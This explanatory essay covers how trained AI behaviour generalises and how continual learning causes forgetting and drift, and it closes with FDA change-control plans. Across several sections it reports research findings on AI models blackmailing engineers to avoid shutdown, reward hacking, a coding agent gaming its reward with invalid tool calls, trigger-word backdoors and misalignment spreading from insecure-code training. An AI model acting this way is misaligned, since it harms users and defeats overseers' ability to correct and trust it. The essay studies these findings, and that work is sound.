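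Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to the comparison between evolution and AI training. In each generation, animals perform billions of learning steps during their lives. What they learned is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the traits of the next generation. Learning within a lifetime was therefore always much faster than evolution, and human abilities could leap ahead once people began passing on large amounts of knowledge. AI training does not lose its progress in this way, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap.

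This is a strong objection to predicting a sudden jump in ability from human history, but it gives much less reason to expect that goals will carry over. The CoinRun agents kept everything they learned from one training step to the next, and they still ran past the coin.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model for AI training. He instead compares programmers to an imaginary designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to spread their genes. Ev designed their drives and their way of learning, tested them in Africa, and then left them alone. When she returned, she found ice cream, video games and birth control. Many of these satisfied the drives she had designed more directly than anything in the test environment did, but without the effects she had wanted.

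In this version, the learners themselves change the conditions. Humans try out ideas, keep the ones that work and build on them, which gives them options that Ev never tested. Byrnes expects that an AI able to do this in every field would surprise its programmers for the same reason. He thinks Pope concentrates on how ideas pass between minds and neglects how people select and accumulate them.

Byrnes acknowledges that Ev's long absence is the weak point in the comparison, because programmers can watch their systems and intervene. Beren Millidge also makes a serious argument that goals should carry over further than skills, because people usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly plague can still be firmly against making one, and an AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to abilities it acquired later. Byrnes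 replies that this assumes the AI has learned the preference in a form that will survive new ideas and options, which is what is in doubt. He remains mostly pessimistic. We cannot tell from human history which view is right, but experiments on how training generalises may help.

### What helps good behaviour carry over?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has compared several ways of training them to behave well. It had earlier put models from various developers into fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test.

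A perfect score on a known test could mean that the models learned only to pass that test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on this with older Claude models. Training a model directly on situations like those in the test improved its score there, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to give good advice to users facing a dilemma worked better. In these examples, the user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model has to help the user think it through. The model never faced the dilemma itself in this training, yet its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

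Including reasons in the training examples seems to help. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included cut it to 3%. According to the same summary, 3 million tokens of advice examples helped as much as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test.

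Giving a reason may partly serve the same purpose as moving the coin, by helping to separate the intended rule from others that fit the same behaviour. A model that refuses to blackmail an engineer may have learned not to blackmail engineers, to be careful in scenarios that look like tests, or not to harm people for its own protection. The refusal fits all three rules, but a reason that mentions the harm to the engineer fits the last one best. This would explain the results, though they do not prove it.

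Other experiments suggest it is hard to predict how far a lesson will spread. In *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Scott Alexander describes work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Another model learned to use 19th-century names for birds, and then expressed 19th-century views about women. Some people found this encouraging, since it suggested that lessons from a few good examples might also spread widely.

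But a later experiment found much narrower effects. Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The resulting model cheated readily on graded tasks. On tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused, for instance, to help with a terrorist plot. However, when the researchers told it that its work would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do.

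This fits Højmark and colleagues' view that reward-seeking can depend on context, and it means that good behaviour in ordinary conversation is limited evidence of a model's goals. A model may behave well with users and badly when there are signs that a grader is watching, or the other way round. Tests of its goals therefore need to vary those signs, much as the CoinRun researchers had to vary the coin's position.

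Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because they show that some kinds of training carry over further than others without showing that any kind carries over everywhere. Both teams drew their conclusions from experiments on Claude, not from evolution, so their findings do not depend on who is right about contraception.

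## Does an agent stay reliable if it goes on learning after release?

The tests on o3 and Claude describe those models at particular stages of training. An animal goes on learning all its life, and the closest machine counterpart is a system whose weights or stored memory keep changing while people use it. (In-context learning leaves the weights as they were.)

A fixed system is easier to test than one that keeps learning. Suppose a fixed system passes 300 randomly chosen tests without a failure. A system that failed 1% of the time would do this only about once in 20 tries (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true failure rate is probably below 1%. This evidence holds as long as neither the system nor the conditions change. If conditions change, a fixed system repeats its mistakes until someone replaces it. A learning system can correct them, but the test results then apply to an earlier version of it.

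Factories already face this choice, and their results depend partly on how a model goes on learning. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used maintenance data from Bosch covering 25 product configurations over five years. A prediction model had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the older ones still in production. Methods designed for this cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as simply training the model further on new data.

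### When new learning overwrites old

In catastrophic forgetting, a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. This happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Take a tiny network that computes

output = a × x₁ + b × x₂,

where a and b are both 1. It correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). It then trains on a new fact, that (1, 0) should give 3. Only a affects this answer, so training raises a to 3, and the network now gives 4 for the old input. If training had included the old example too, a method called replay, it could have settled on a = 3 and b = −1, which gets both right. But developers do not always have the old data, and the more a model learns, the more it has to rehearse.

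In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting in a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They taught it 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using many paraphrases of each. The model's score on a different set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89% when training could change every weight, and by 71% when training changed only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA).

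Their remedy gives the model a million memory slots, of which it consults only a few for each word, and updates only the slots that matter most for the new fact. The score for each slot is

share of current use × log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)],

where B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that all of them use scores 0, however busy it is now, because log(1,001/1,001) is 0. For a slot that only nine of them use, the logarithm is about 4.6. The model updated the 500 top-scoring slots at each step and learned the new facts at least as well, while its score on the other questions fell by only 11%. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such slots to existing pretrained models and also found little forgetting, though the balance between learning and retention varied with the task.

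Forgetting also depends on how far training moves a model from its earlier behaviour. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on fixed answers. Both could reach similar scores on a new task, but reinforcement learning did far less damage to old abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers on the new task,

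sum of p × log(p / q),

where p is the old probability of each answer and q is the new one. If a model splits its answers evenly between two options, a shift to 60/40 gives a divergence of 0.02 and a shift to 90/10 gives 0.51. In a small image-recognition experiment, this measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in language models for 71%.

Reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised training does because it starts from answers the model already gives and makes the good ones more common. It has no other special protection against forgetting. When the supervised answers were chosen to be as close as possible to the original model's behaviour, the model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

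*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) turns this finding into a training method. One copy of a model is given a worked example and acts as the teacher. Another copy answers without the example, and training moves its answers towards the teacher's. On a test of choosing software tools, the model solved 42% of problems unaided and 100% with a suitable example in its input, so the copy with the example could teach the other. A model trained this way learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones, whereas a model given ordinary supervised training lost each skill once training on the next began.

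The method also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary training and 91% for a model that could look up the right article. However, training takes about four times as long, some forgetting remains, and the method works poorly in small models, which learn too little from the examples. Some student models also copied the teacher model in opening answers with "Based on the text..." even though they had been given no text.

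More recently, Han, Song and Park (2026) found in *A Deafening Silence* that forgetting was concentrated in the weights a model uses to produce words that rarely appear in the new data. A small change to the training procedure prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable. Repairing those weights afterwards recovered less than 5%, so they have to be protected during training.

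### When a network can no longer learn

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can lose much of its ability to learn new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, gave networks a long series of equally difficult tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. On early tasks, networks got up to 88% of pictures they hadn't trained on right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple one-layer network, or worse.

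The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With a standard training method, it walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, the robot improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and by 20 million steps it failed every time. A learner's own behaviour changes what it experiences, so the problem it faces can shift even in a stable environment.

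In the failing networks, many units had become inactive or nearly identical to others, and weights had often grown large. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing the least useful units with fresh random ones. It tracks each unit's usefulness as

0.99 × old value + 0.01 × size of output × total size of outgoing weights.

A new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it cannot disturb what the network already does, and it is protected from replacement for a time so that it can become useful. Replacement is slow; in one experiment, about one unit in a layer of 512 was replaced every 200 updates. Networks that replaced units this way kept learning through 5,000 picture tasks, and the robot kept adapting to new floors.

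The method adds variation and selection to a process that otherwise only makes small corrections. But a simpler penalty on large weights also preserved much of the networks' plasticity without random replacement. The researchers did not test large language models because the repeated training runs would have been too expensive, and they note that the problem may not appear over a few tasks.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

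Further training can teach a model its new task and leave it able to learn more, but still change behaviour that nobody meant to change. The best-known case is the model that praised Hitler after learning to write insecure code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an unexplained security flaw. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to coding, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

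Models trained on the same flawed code did not become broadly misaligned if the user in each example had asked for insecure code, say for teaching, so the code alone does not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that models generalise from the intent the examples imply, which is malicious when the assistant slips flaws into code for an unsuspecting user and helpful when the user has asked for them.

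Some of these changes would be easy to miss in testing. The researchers trained a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the request. Misaligned answers were also more common when a question resembled the training examples in format, such as by asking for an answer written as code. Stopping training early did not solve the problem, because the misalignment grew while the model was still getting better at its intended task.

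Checking the training data may not be enough either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated lists of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining lists could still make it misaligned. Even harmless data can weaken safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers trained models on 100 ordinary examples, chosen because they conflicted least with the models' safety training. The models then complied with more than half of the harmful requests in a standard test.

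Some findings are encouraging. Betley and colleagues report work in which the effect appeared only when insecure examples made up at least 75% of the training data, and a little further training on good examples greatly reduced it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly. Developers might use this activity to decide what to test, though it will miss some cases.

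### Memory outside the weights

Most language models avoid these problems by not changing their weights after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a chatbot that seems to remember its user is usually reading notes from a separate database. *DYNA* (2026) extends this approach by storing all new information in an external network of facts, so the model's weights never change and it cannot suffer catastrophic forgetting.

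Looking things up also works well for exact details. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech that trains models on invented events set between 2030 and 2035. One model reached 79% accuracy with Synapse, compared with 54% with an earlier method. But the updated models were sometimes worse than a model that searched a database at recalling exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed.

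However, an agent's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a coding agent whose weights stayed the same while it wrote down strategies from its past work and read them before new tasks. Before it had any notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of ordinary software tasks, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

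An agent can also learn the wrong measure of success from its memory, the same mistake that Cape gannets make with fishing boats. The researchers gave agents records of an action earning good ratings, then a new case in which that action would be harmful. One medical agent, whose records favoured reassurance, advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models chose the previously successful action over the user's or the business's real interests in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote these cases to be tempting, so the figure does not estimate how often this mistake happens in ordinary use.

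### Updates every few hours

A few companies do change the weights of released models often. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its suggestion model on users' responses to the suggestions. After one such update, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The company now trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company can release a new version every five hours. It collects users' reactions, converts them into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs a set of tests before release. In a comparison of versions among real users, dissatisfied replies fell by about 3%.

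Composer also learned to increase its reward without doing better work. The training system originally discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. Later it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The team changed the rewards in both cases.

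Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulation, so each attempt works like a bug report. But this holds only when someone notices the cheating. If an agent asks too many questions, users get annoyed and the problem shows up in the statistics. If it writes code with a subtle security flaw, its user may be happy with it for months.

Each version of Composer stays fixed while people use it, whereas an animal learns continuously, so the company can test every version. But frequent updates make it more likely that the tests will eventually miss a fault. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that the tests miss. After 100 updates, or about three weeks at one every five hours, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

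### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer ordinarily needs to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. That would make frequent retraining impractical. Instead, the manufacturer can specify future changes in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

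The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three things in a plan. For an imaginary program that looks for tumours in lung scans, they might be:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| The planned changes | Retrain the program on images from two new models of scanner |
| How the maker will develop, check and introduce them | Test each update on 2,000 scans not used in training, and release it only if it finds at least 92% of tumours on every scanner, old and new |
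| The likely impact | Estimate the harm from missed tumours and false alarms, and explain how the tests limit it |

Such a plan can deal well with catastrophic forgetting, because the maker knows which old abilities matter and can test them again. It can also catch loss of plasticity, because an update will not pass if the system has failed to learn the new scanners.

If the plan had instead allowed each update to find one percentage point fewer tumours than the version before it, ten updates could all pass and the program would end up finding ten points fewer. A fixed minimum prevents this slow decline. Reusing the same 2,000 scans for every update creates another problem, because developers may gradually tune the program to those scans.

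A plan covers only the changes that someone thought to include, and its tests cannot detect effects that nobody thought to look for. This limitation is modest for a program that reads one kind of scan and gives one kind of answer, but much more serious for a general-purpose agent. A maker that planned to improve an agent's coding would probably test its coding, and those tests would have missed the hostile answers that Betley and colleagues' models gave to questions about other subjects.

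The maker would also have to decide what counts as a change. Shao and colleagues' coding agent became less safe through notes it wrote during ordinary work, so a plan to test the agent only after retraining would not have led to any tests. One solution is to treat the stored notes as part of the product and test them with the model before the agent may use them.
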